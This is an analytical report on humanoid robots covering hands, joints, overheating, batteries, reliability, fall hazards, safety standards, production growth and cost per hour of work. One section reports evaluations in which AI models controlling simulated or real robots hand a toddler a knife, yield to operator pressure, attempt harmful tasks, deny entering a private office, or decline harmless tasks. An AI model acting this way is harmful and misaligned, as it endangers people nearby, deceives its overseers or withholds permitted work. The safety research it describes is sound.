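Boston Dynamics chose a simple gripper for its humanoid Atlas rather than copy the human hand, because the gripper has to lift heavy objects and survive if the robot hits a table or falls. That gripper had seven degrees of freedom, and the company has since built a hand with four fingers. *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". The article concludes that hands of human size and shape are fragile,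 expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations.

A founder of the hand start-up Kyber Labs told Koetsier that no robot hands were doing routine work. That is probably too strong. Pei cites industry reports of robot hands assembling small motors in nine to ten seconds each and sorting parcels and medicines, though most customers are still running trials. Many of the hands in use are simple designs with six independent joints, and these hands are stiff, strong and cheap.

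### Motors in the fingers or in the forearm

Most of the muscles that bend a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. Robot designers can copy this arrangement or put a small motor at each joint.

In January 2026, Plus One Robotics chief executive Erik Nieves told Axios that robots would need tiny motors in every knuckle to match human dexterity, and that such motors did not exist. The Wuji Hand and Dex5-S do have a separate motor for each independent joint. But motors 6 to 8 mm across produce limited force, and a finger has little room to get rid of their heat. His objection therefore still applies to a hand that must be both human-sized and strong.

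Motors at the joints make a hand easier to control, because the controller can calculate a finger's position almost exactly from its motor's position. This also makes the hand easier to simulate, so policies trained in simulation transfer to the real hand more reliably.

Tendons allow a robot hand's motors to sit in the forearm, which leaves room for larger motors and keeps the fingers light. Analysts of Tesla's patents describe 25 motors in each forearm of the latest Optimus, although Tesla still counts the hand among its unsolved problems. The Mimic M1, an industrial hand with motors in the forearm, weighs about 4 pounds (1.8 kg) and can lift up to 55 pounds (25 kg), according to Electronics360's *New robotic gripper handles fragile items while lifting up to 55 lbs* (2026).

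*CRAFT* (2026) compared a tendon-driven hand with LEAP, a hand with motors at its joints, using identical motors in both. The tendon-driven hand resisted a stronger pull on a bent finger because the tendon carried part of the load. LEAP needed more power to hold a weight still, and its motors heated up.

Tendons stretch, rub and go slack, so the motor's position no longer shows exactly where the finger is. Abuelsamen reports that a tendon hand called Ruka-v2 has errors of several degrees. On a finger 8 cm long, an error of five degrees at the base moves the tip by about 7 mm, enough to miss a shirt button. Another research hand, the Faive Hand, failed to turn a cube because its joint-angle estimates were inaccurate, especially while it was touching the cube.

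The hand designer Rob Knight told Humanoid.guide that tendons perform better but are "a pain to assemble and maintain". He has stopped using them in standard robots, though he expects to return to them eventually.

Newer designs reduce some of these problems. *Design and Validation of an Antagonistic Tendon-Driven Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) describes a hand in which tendons pull each joint in both directions. Its joints can follow movements that repeat 12 times a second. Xiaomi uses tendons for strong gripping and other drives to spread the fingers and move the thumb across the palm.

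### Why soft fingertips wear out

A soft fingertip flattens against an object and touches more of its surface, so it can hold the object with a lighter squeeze. Touch sensors work best near the fingertip's surface, because a thick, hard cover would spread out the pressure before it reached them. As a result, every grasp rubs and knocks the hand's softest material and most delicate wiring.

In a durability test, ORCA, an open-source tendon-driven hand, completed 10,000 cycles, but the silicone skin on two fingertips degraded after about 2,000 to 4,000 grasps. Sensor wires snapped in three fingertips after about 4,500 to 7,000. A new fingertip could detect a force of 0.05 N, the weight of a sheet of paper, but a worn one needed 6.38 N, the weight of about 650 g. The worn fingertip would therefore crush many fragile objects before detecting them.

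Engineers can make the skin replaceable. In one design, the skin contains only magnetic material and the electronics sit underneath, so a technician can swap the skin without rewiring the finger. A policy trained with the old skin still works with the new one.

Robots may also need far fewer sensors than people have. In one simulation, researchers removed 71 of the 92 touch sensors from a Shadow hand and kept 93% of its performance. Another team had a robot rotate objects without a camera, using only 16 sensors that registered contact or no contact. Touch still made a clear difference on harder tasks. In tests of RealDexUMI, a robot succeeded in 88.75% of attempts with touch and 70% without it. These results fit Brooks's view that touch is important, but they don't support the idea that a robot needs thousands of receptors for every job.

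Of the 113 methods that Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight ran on a real robot hand with a policy that used data from its touch sensors. Better sensors will therefore bring limited gains until developers also train policies to use them.

### Hours to failure

A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, according to Pei. If it works around the clock, that is about 400 an hour. The table uses this rate to convert test results into hours of work. The figures for the low-cost Aero Hand Open come from *Aero Hand Open* (2026), which does not mention any load in the hand.

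| Hand or part | Result | Equivalent hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Some popular hands, lifting 5 kg | Fail after about 50 grasps | 0.1 |
| ORCA fingertip skin | Degrades after 2,000–4,000 grasps | 5–10 |
| ORCA sensor wires | Snap after 4,500–7,000 grasps | 11–18 |
| Honda hand, lifting 5 kg | Completed 24,000 cycles | 60 |
| Leading products | Makers claim 300,000–500,000 cycles | 750–1,250 |
| Aero Hand Open | Completed over 400,000 cycles | 1,000 |
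| Honda hand, all loads | Completed over 450,000 cycles | 1,125 |

The results depend heavily on the load. Opening and closing an empty hand mainly tests its motors and cables. Only about 5% of Honda's cycles involved lifting 5 kg, but those 24,000 lifts are still far more than the 50 that companies installing robots report for some popular hands.

A hand that lasted 300,000 to 500,000 cycles would need replacing after one to two months of continuous warehouse work. Pei warns that this is only a calculation, since a maker's test may use lighter loads or a different definition of failure. Pei argues that industry will need hands that last at least a million cycles and have parts technicians can replace quickly. A robot would also wear out its delicate hand more slowly if it used that hand only when necessary and a simple gripper for everything else.

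Tendon designs move some of the wear from the hand to the forearm. In its trial at BMW, Figure found that the forearm failed more often than any other part.

### What gears do to a joint

The same choice between strength and sensitivity affects every joint in the body. Gears increase a motor's turning force, or torque, at the cost of speed. With a gear ratio of *N* and no friction:

torque at the joint = *N* × torque of the motor

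resistance to being pushed = *N*² × inertia of the motor

A joint with a gear ratio of 100 is ten times as strong as one with the same motor and a ratio of 10, but its inertia, or resistance to a change in speed, is 100 times as great when something pushes on the arm. Friction in the gears makes the arm even harder to push. When a highly geared arm hits a door frame, it does not give way as a person's arm would, so the frame and the gear teeth take the shock.

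High gear ratios also make contact harder to detect. A controller can estimate the force on a joint from the electric current in its motor, but friction in the gears hides small forces. If friction is 5% of the torque in a joint that produces 100 newton-metres, a force of up to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, could go undetected at a hand half a metre from the joint. A joint with a tenth of the torque and the same percentage of friction could detect 1 newton at the same distance.

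A lower gear ratio makes a joint more sensitive and easier to push back, but the motor then has to produce more torque, which takes more current. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so halving the gear ratio makes the same motor produce four times as much heat while holding the same load. A larger motor would run cooler but add weight to the limb.

Engineers can avoid part of the trade-off by putting a force sensor on the output side of the gears, or a spring between the gears and the limb. Software also helps. Honda's hand can detect when a finger moving at 1.23 metres a second hits an obstacle, then switch to a control mode that absorbs the force. Muscles still do better overall. The consulting firm McKinsey, in *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality*, judges that robot motors and gears lag far behind muscles in strength for their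 size, speed of response and control.

### Overheating

In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies the movements of a person's whole body. Understanding AI reports that it worked well, but that the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes of continuous use. If the researchers ran the robot for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

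Crouching made the problem worse. When a robot stands with straight legs, its frame carries most of its weight, but when its knees are bent, its motors have to hold it up. If a 66 kg robot crouches with its knees 20 cm in front of its centre of gravity, each knee motor and its gears must supply about 65 newton-metres of torque continuously, which heats the motor even though nothing moves. Picking boxes off a low shelf therefore strains the legs more than walking across a flat floor.

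Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has had the same problem. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box weighing a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes. It then had to cool for 30 to 60 minutes, so it could work for only 8–14% of the time. Unitree has improved the design, and operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest. That is 33–60% of the time, or 2.7 to 4.8 hours in an eight-hour shift.

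It is unclear how many other robots share this limit. Understanding AI notes that other makers have occasionally mentioned heat, but that outsiders know more about Unitree's robots because so many researchers buy them. Unitree also keeps its prices low by using cheaper parts, which may make overheating worse. Figure's robot worked ten-hour shifts at BMW, so some humanoids can work all day, at least when the task is light and mostly done standing. The G1's figures are a poor guide to how larger industrial robots will perform, though other cheap robots may well have similar problems.

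### Batteries and running time

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey, while factory and warehouse shifts last eight to 12 hours.

A rough calculation shows why. Gu and colleagues' measure of walking efficiency puts current humanoids above 0.7, and the average humanoid in 2025 weighed 66 kg. At a slow walk of one metre a second, the power needed is at least:

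0.7 × 66 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 1 m/s ≈ 450 watts

At that rate, two to four hours of walking takes 0.9 to 1.8 kilowatt-hours. A battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram would need to weigh 4.5 to 9 kg, which a humanoid can carry. Standing still usually takes less power than walking, while lifting objects and running a large AI model on board take more.

Running for eight hours on one charge is much harder. To double its running time, a robot with a 9 kg battery needs one more than twice as heavy, because it also has to carry the extra weight. On the same assumptions, the battery would grow to about 22 kg and the whole robot to 79 kg, which would make a fall more dangerous. Better efficiency would help far more. If the original robot walked as efficiently as a person (0.2 on the same measure), its 9 kg battery would last about 14 hours.

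Companies don't have to wait for that. McKinsey describes two ways to cover a shift with current batteries:

- **Swapping.** Someone, or the robot itself, exchanges the battery in a few minutes. A robot that runs for two to four hours needs one to three swaps in eight hours. At five minutes each, it loses at most 15 minutes, or 3% of the shift.
- **Fast charging.** The robot charges during breaks or between shifts. If it runs for three hours and charges for one, it can work 75% of the time, so an employer needs four robots to keep three at work. To put 1.8 kilowatt-hours into a battery in half an hour, a charger must supply at least 3.6 kilowatts, more than a typical household kettle uses.

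Swapping batteries is better for continuous work, provided the employer buys spares. Charging suits jobs that already have long pauses. McKinsey adds that batteries that store more energy are more likely to overheat and need more protection, while safer types last more years but store less energy.

The calculation above suggests that McKinsey is too pessimistic about batteries in factories. McKinsey calls the battery the main obstacle to long running times and expects it to keep humanoids in pilot projects until makers solve the problem. But factory staff can swap batteries, and robots have already worked shifts of eight to ten hours. Battery life limits wheeled humanoids even less, since they can carry a heavier battery and use no power to stay upright. It is a greater limit for legged robots that must work far from a charger, such as on a building site.

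### What a skilled operator can do through the robot

When a robot fails at a task, teleoperation can show whether its hardware or its software is at fault. If a skilled person can do the task by controlling the robot remotely, the hardware is good enough for that task and the software is lacking. The Optimus robots that served drinks in 2024 passed this test for simple bar work.

Operators have since done much harder tasks. In a feasibility study that Pei describes, surgeons used a teleoperated humanoid to remove the gallbladders of live pigs by keyhole surgery. The robot had commercial hands with only six degrees of freedom, which suggests that a simple hand can do delicate work if it holds the right instrument. AgiBot's operators have recorded more than a million demonstrations with 100 robots, some of which have hands. The recordings total 2,976 hours, or less than 11 seconds each on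 average, so they show that the hardware can do many short actions but provide little evidence about long jobs.

Failures are harder to interpret, because the operator's controls may have caused them. In one study, people steering a robot hand with a camera-based system never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. Such systems lose track of fingers that the camera can't see, and the operator can't feel what the robot hand touches. The researchers built another system, DexDirect, which lets a person move the robot's arm directly while a webcam follows the fingers. It produced 3.2 times as many successful demonstrations as one rival system and 17.2 times as many as another.

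Teleoperation also makes people much slower. In a project called DexWild, people using their own hands, in gloves that recorded their movements, collected demonstrations 4.6 times as fast as they did by teleoperation. A device called DEXOP allows a more direct comparison because it connects a person's hand mechanically, without motors, to a robot hand, so the person moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on them. People worked 2.4 to eight times as fast with DEXOP as by teleoperation. The shape and joints of a robot hand therefore don't explain most of the slowness, although the DEXOP results don't show whether motors could move the fingers as quickly or strongly as a person does.

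Restoring some of the operator's sense of touch helps, but the benefit varies. Nine operators wearing small vibrating pads on their fingers improved their success rates on six tasks by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. In another experiment, a device that pressed patterns onto the operator's fingertips made their movements 29–79% closer to those they would make with their own hands.

A robot's software doesn't have to work through the operator's controls, so it may eventually do better than the operator. One research team had a person steer the arm while a trained policy controlled the fingers using touch. Together they succeeded in 90% of grasps, including grasps of objects the policy had not seen before. An operator's failure is therefore good evidence of a hardware limit only when the cause is visible, as when Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve.

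The test also doesn't measure endurance. TWIST let a person carry out whole-body tasks through a humanoid, so the robot's body was good enough by this standard, but it had to stop and cool down after five to ten minutes.

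## Can humanoids work for long without failing or hurting anyone?

An employer needs a robot to repeat its task hundreds of times a shift with little help and without injuring anyone. No maker appears to have published evidence that a legged humanoid can do this among people. This is hard partly because small error rates add up over a day's work. A legged robot can also fall on someone, and the AI model controlling it may carry out an instruction that it would classify as dangerous in a chat.

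### How small error rates add up

If a job has *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of finishing without an error is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a robot finishes a 100-step job without an error about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Short demonstrations hide this problem. As Newman points out, a video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

In many jobs, one error does not spoil the rest of the work, so the number of failures per shift matters more than whether there are any. Galbot's pharmacy robot took 40 seconds an item in May 2026. At that speed, a robot makes 720 picks in an eight-hour shift. With the 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial, it would fail about 29 times, or once every 17 minutes. To fail only once a shift, it would need a success rate of about 99.86%. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) makes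 a similar calculation for a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. If 99% go as intended, the robot still makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

A robot can do much better if it notices its failures and tries again. Suppose it notices a share *d* of them, and a second attempt succeeds with probability *r*. The share of picks that end well is then:

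*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *r*

The table applies this to 720 picks with a first-attempt success rate of 96%.

| What the robot does after a failure | Failures left per shift |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 |
| Notices 90% and retries once, succeeding half the time | 16 |
| Notices 90% and retries once, succeeding 96% of the time | 4 |
| Notices 90% and retries until it thinks it has succeeded | 3 |
| Notices all of them and retries once, succeeding 96% of the time | 1 |

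Noticing errors and retrying also helps robots finish long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step job. If it notices 90% of its errors, and its retries are as reliable as its first attempts, that chance rises to about 90%.

However, a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, such as a crushed box or an unfamiliar shape. Retrying also can't undo some mistakes, like dropping a glass, or fix errors the robot doesn't notice, such as putting the wrong medicine in a customer's bag.

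How many failures a customer will accept depends on how serious each one is. If one of Ambi Robotics' sorters drops a parcel, the only loss is the time someone spends picking it up.

### Interventions and breakdowns

Companies that use humanoids seldom publish how often a person has to step in or how often a robot breaks down. Figure named the forearm as the part that failed most often at BMW, but a buyer would also need to know how often it failed and how long repairs took. Those two numbers determine availability, the share of planned working time in which the robot can work:

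availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that breaks down once every 100 working hours and takes four hours to repair is available 96% of the time. That may be acceptable for one robot, but in a fleet of 50, one would break down about every two hours.

It takes a long time to show that failures are rare. If failures occur at random, a maker can be 95% confident that its robot fails less than once in 1,000 hours only after about 3,000 hours without a failure, three times the target interval. BMW's ten months of ten-hour shifts came to at most about 2,200 hours, too few to show this even if nothing failed. To show that its robots injure people less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without an injury, or 1,000 robots working 3,000 hours each.

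Other faults appear only with wear. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told Understanding AI about a few of the company's humanoids that had been working at customers' sites for some time. When one of them crouched, a leg would fail and the robot would fall over, but the leg worked again once the robot stood up. Engineers eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

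No number of short tests on new robots would have revealed this fault. It was also hard to diagnose, because a technician who stood the robot up to inspect it would have found nothing wrong. Understanding AI predicts that companies will eventually make legged robots safe and useful, but says faster AI progress won't necessarily help with such engineering problems.

### The energy of a fall

A humanoid standing on two legs is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. If its centre of mass is 90 cm above the floor, an uncorrected lean doubles about every fifth of a second. If overheating, a flat battery or a loose cable stops the leg motors, the knees give way and the robot falls.

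This also makes it harder to stop a legged robot safely. In an emergency, a factory can cut the power to a fixed robot arm, and brakes hold its joints in place. Cutting the power to a balancing humanoid may make it fall and hurt someone.

The average humanoid in 2025 weighed 66 kg. If a robot of that weight falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 520 joules, as much as a 5 kg weight dropped from more than ten metres. The floor and the robot's own body absorb some of that energy, but a person underneath could still be badly hurt.

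People who have stood next to a small humanoid may underestimate this danger. Brooks explains that if every length in a robot grows by a factor *s*, its mass grows by *s*³. A robot 50% taller with the same proportions therefore needs about 3.4 times as much energy to move in the same way, and one twice as tall needs eight times as much. The increase could be even greater, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only by *s*², so a larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs.

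Brooks's factor of eight leaves out the height of the fall. A robot that is twice as tall also falls twice as far, so the energy grows by *s*⁴:

energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height ∝ *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴

By this calculation, a half-size copy of the average humanoid would weigh about 8 kg and release about 32 joules, a sixteenth as much as the full-size robot. A small robot's safety record is therefore weak evidence of how safe a large one would be, although real robots are not exact scale models.

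Brooks's other concern is the legs. Current humanoids are stiff and keep their balance by putting a lot of energy into their leg motors. When a robot recovers from a stumble, its feet push that energy into the ground, but if it falls, its legs may swing fast and hit whatever is in the way. Brooks was once much too close to Agility's Digit when it fell, and he advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. He accepts that newer control methods have made falls less common, which lowers the risk to people nearby, though each fall is just as dangerous.

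### Barriers, distance, softer bodies and wheels

**Enclosures**, which Agility was still using in early September 2026, are the simplest protection. A robot that falls inside one can damage itself or its load but not hurt a worker. But enclosures take up floor space and limit robots to jobs that people don't need to share. They also weaken the argument that a humanoid can fit into a workplace built for people.

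**Slowing or stopping near people** would let a robot leave its enclosure, and Agility plans to use this method. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while it approaches at 1 metre a second, the gap between them shrinks by 2.6 metres every second. A robot that needs one second to detect the person and stop must therefore start reacting at least 2.6 metres away, and farther if it could fall forwards. If people passed 20 times an hour in a busy aisle and each stop lasted 30 seconds, the robot would lose ten minutes of work every hour. Stopping also doesn't protect anyone from a power failure, because the robot needs power to stay upright.

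On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work safely near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls it a milestone for the industry. The design still needs testing in ordinary workplaces.

**Light, compliant bodies** make a fall less harmful. Halving a robot's weight halves the energy of a fall from the same height. Soft coverings and flexible joints spread the impact over a longer distance, which reduces the force. If a surface gives way by 4 cm instead of 1 cm, the average force is a quarter as great. 1X built its home robot this way but still excluded families with young children from its test programme. Lighter robots can generally lift less.

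A robot on wheels won't fall over when its power fails, though its arms can still hit someone or drop something. Brooks says even wheeled robots have great difficulty getting safety approval, and he expects walking robots to find it harder.

### Safety standards and the law

ISO 25785-1 is the planned international safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Shortly before 21 September 2026, a guide written for the French publication Robot Magazine reviewed five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots, presumably including this one. ISO had not published any of the five at that point, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

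Humanoids can be used legally without a safety standard written for them. In the European Union, a maker can assess a machine's risks itself and show that it meets general safety requirements. The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, and Le Fil Robotique notes that changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay it. In the United States, employers have a general duty to protect workers from serious known hazards. Without a specific standard, each maker has to justify its own limits on how often a robot may fall and how hard it may hit someone.

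Employers can already use a legged humanoid inside an enclosure. Fixed arms and wheeled industrial robots can share a floor with workers if they meet the existing standards for those machines. A legged humanoid can do so only if the maker and employer justify it through their own risk assessment, which is much harder for a 66 kg machine that may fall.

Developers expect this to change soon. In a comment under Brooks's 2025 essay, someone who appeared to work for Agility said that standards bodies were extending the rules for industrial robots to cover humanoids. The commenter called 24 months, or about autumn 2027, a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its enclosure in industrial settings. Brooks was not convinced. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start leaving their enclosures by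 about April 2028 but says the standards are far from ready.

He also quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies AI training data. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to learn from every failure. His company could profit from selling such systems, but he is right that a home with children, pets and half-hidden objects will produce many situations that a factory test would miss.

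China is writing its own standards. The country's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings, as Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports. In August, the industry ministry proposed at least 100 by 2028, covering safety, testing and ways to grade a robot's abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The number of standards reflects how much effort officials are making, but it is not evidence that any robot is safe.

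Research has the same gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

### AI models that are safe in text but not in control

A robot that never falls can still hurt someone by doing the wrong thing. In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues published tests of the five latest publicly available Claude models. Each model responded to six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then while controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but much less safe when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although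 it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, and they warn that the rates do not reflect how often models would fail in the real world. But the results show that a developer can't rely on a model's good behaviour in text when deciding whether to let it control a robot.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly blame poor perception, because the models often failed to understand their surroundings. If that explains the knife result, better vision and spatial reasoning should help. But poor perception can't fully explain the office result, because a model that suspects it entered the office but denies it is being dishonest.

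Another test points more strongly to decisions than to perception. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models 11 laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounded harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous to follow. In one, a person asks the robot to clear a knife off a cutting board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models faced each task in six settings, from a written question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the danger. If a model refused, a simulated operator pressed it up to three times without adding information about the hazard.

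Across the six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% of attempts in chat to 47% when the models controlled the arm. The models put the knife in the toy box in 69 of 120 attempts in the two settings where they acted step by step, compared with 4 of 240 in the four settings where they gave a single answer.

Nearly all of the increase came from three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. The two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

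In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had identified the hazard before acting. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in all but one of its unsafe attempts. The models also gave in to the operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. This suggests that training taught them to be careful in conversation, and that this caution only partly carries over to robot commands.

Perception still matters, particularly during continuous control. When the models acted step by step, their output did not mention the hazard in 32% of unsafe attempts, compared with 3% when they gave a single answer. A model may detect a hazard without reporting it, so these figures only roughly indicate what it perceived.

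*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) also found both problems. It tested 12 general-purpose models in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as a cat sitting in the path of a closing microwave door. Ten of the models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of attempts when controlling the robot. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

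The same study tested eight VLAs, which almost never refused a task. They did little harm only because they could rarely do what they were asked, and further training on the tasks made them more harmful. Robots could therefore become more dangerous as they become more skilled, unless developers also train them to recognise when to stop.

Models do not always refuse orders, even openly dangerous ones. RoboHarm, a September 2026 test by the company Robocurve, used real two-armed robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or the specialised policy MolmoAct2. Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) reports that the tasks included stabbing a baby doll. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) counts 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task.

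Training can reduce the problem. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers trained Physical Intelligence's π0 to control a real arm using only safe tasks, and it completed hazardous versions of those tasks, such as mixing cleaning products, in 39.6% of trials. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut that to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% before, 47.4% after). The test covered only five kinds of hazard, and a home contains far more. A robot can also become too cautious. Alt found signs that the safest models in *SayDo* sometimes declined harmless tasks.

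Popular AI argues that a model's refusals are too weak a barrier and that the machine needs its own limits. Fixed limits on speed and force would make collisions less harmful whatever the model decided, but a robot could stay within them and still hand a toddler a knife. A factory can keep children and knives away from the robot, while a home robot has to recognise the danger and respond to it.

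## Can enough robots be built, and at what cost per hour of work?

If production grew at the rate in one recent headline, the world would be making 20,000 humanoids a week by about the middle of 2028. At slower rates that fit the same shipment data, it would reach that level in 2029. Cost may be the tighter limit. Agility Robotics' own figures show its next robot costing less than a warehouse worker only if it works well beyond a single shift, and they assume the robot keeps up with the worker.

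### The growth sum

Twenty thousand robots a week is about a million a year, or 260,000 a quarter. Manufacturers shipped about 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, so output would have to grow just over 16-fold. If it grows by a share *g* every quarter, the number of quarters needed is:

ln(260,000 / 16,000) / ln(1 + *g*)

*The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, reported that third-quarter shipments were "up 45%", without giving the base. The figure matches an increase over the first-half average of 11,000 a quarter. In a growing market, second-quarter shipments were probably above that average, so growth from the second quarter to the third was probably less than 45%. For example, steady growth of 29% a quarter would fit the same totals, with shipments of about 9,600, 12,400 and 16,000 in the first three quarters.

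| Growth per quarter | Where the rate comes from | When output reaches 20,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Third quarter of 2026 against the average of the first two | Mid-2028 |
| 41% | Fourfold growth a year, about the pace of the first half of 2026 | August 2028 |
| 33% | Counterpoint's forecast of 210% growth for 2026 | Early 2029 |
| 29% | Steady growth through the first three quarters of 2026 | Spring 2029 |
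| 14% | A forecast of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030 | Late 2031 |

The last row uses a projection that TechNode reported in August. IDC's figure for 2030 is similar, at 510,000. Omdia expects annual shipments to pass a million in the early 2030s, according to Fortune. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) gives Omdia's forecast for 2035 as about 2.6 million.

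Analysts have been too cautious recently. Morgan Stanley began 2026 by forecasting 14,000 shipments in China for the year, then doubled that to 28,000 and in June raised it to 50,000, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports. But AgiBot's own revenue target also implies growth slower than 45% a quarter. The company wants more than 10 billion yuan in revenue by 2027, Counterpoint Research reports. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 206,000 yuan ($31,000) per robot shipped, and at that average, 10 billion yuan would mean roughly 49,000 robots. If AgiBot kept its third-quarter market share, the whole industry would ship about 170,000 robots in 2027. That is close to what 29% growth a quarter would produce, while 45% would produce about 260,000.

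Older industries took longer to grow by this much. Ford's output of the Model T rose about 16-fold in four years, from roughly 10,700 cars in 1909 to 170,000 in 1913. World sales of plug-in cars took about six years to grow by a similar factor, from roughly 120,000 in 2012 to 2 million in 2018. The humanoid industry would have to grow as much in less than two years to meet the mid-2028 date.

At 45% growth a quarter, output doubles every five and a half months. If a parts supplier needs a year to build and equip a new factory, it has to plan for four and a half times today's orders and pay for the machines before those orders arrive. Suppliers that doubt the forecasts will build less capacity, which will slow the robot makers' growth however strong demand is.

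### Parts and trade restrictions

Car factories have plenty of room to build robots. A million humanoids at the 2025 average of 66 kg would weigh as much as about 44,000 cars, fewer than one large car plant makes in a year. A converted car plant, such as Tesla's at Fremont, can provide floor space, staff and assembly lines, but its presses and paint shops can't make the small precision parts inside a robot's joints.

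A Unitree G1 has 29 joints. Building 20,000 robots of similar design a week, or about a million a year, would require about 30 million geared motors a year. Factories worldwide install roughly half a million industrial robots a year, most with about six joints, so the humanoids would need around ten times as many geared joints as those arms. Many humanoids use simpler gears than industrial arms do, which makes the gap easier to close.

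**Planetary roller screws** turn a motor's rotation into a straight push along a limb. Threaded rollers around a central screw share the load, so a small screw can survive the shock of a footstep. Suppliers need specialised machines to grind the hardened steel threads to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Tesla has used these screws in Optimus prototypes, while Unitree's robots rely mainly on rotary motors at the joints, so a shortage of screws would hold back some designs much more than others.

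**Hands** add many small motors to each robot. Analysts of Tesla's patents describe 25 in each forearm, and at that count, building 20,000 robots a week would take a million hand motors a week. Replacing worn hands raises demand further. If hands last 1,000 hours and robots work 4,000 hours a year, each robot needs about four pairs a year, and a fleet of a million robots needs about eight million hands.

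**Rare-earth magnets** make electric motors small and strong. The main supply concern is that China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets containing them, and Musk said that month that the rule had affected Optimus. Total supply is a smaller concern, because if each robot needed 3 kg of magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes, perhaps one or two per cent of world output.

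**AI chips** are less of a problem in quantity, since a million robots need a few million at most. But some robot makers depend on American suppliers for them. Agility uses Nvidia's Thor computing platform, and Chinese makers that rely on Nvidia could lose access if the United States tightened its export controls.

Agility gets about 75% of its parts from the United States, according to I-Connect007. That reduces its exposure to Chinese export controls, but it still can't finish a robot without the imported quarter. Suppliers elsewhere are adding capacity. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Schaeffler is investing €400 million in humanoids while cutting 3,460 jobs.

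Finished robots face import barriers too. The US Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list (Black, 2026, *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*). Manufacturers outside China shipped fewer than 700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so American buyers who can't import Chinese robots will have to wait for factories that are only now starting up.

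### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

A robot's price says little about whether it is cheaper than a worker. The useful figure is the cost of as much work as a person does in an hour:

cost = (*P* / *H* + *u* + *s*) / *r*

Here *P* is the purchase price, *H* is the number of hours the robot works over its life, *u* is upkeep and computing per hour, *s* is supervision per hour, and *r* is the robot's output relative to a person's.

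If a robot costs $100,000 and works for 10,000 hours, the purchase price comes to $10 per hour. Assuming upkeep and computing together add $3 and supervision adds $6, the total is $19 per hour. If the robot does half as much per hour as a person, replacing one hour of human work takes two robot-hours and costs $38. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
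|---|---|
| None (half human output) | $38 |
| Upkeep and computing halve | $35 |
| Supervision halves | $32 |
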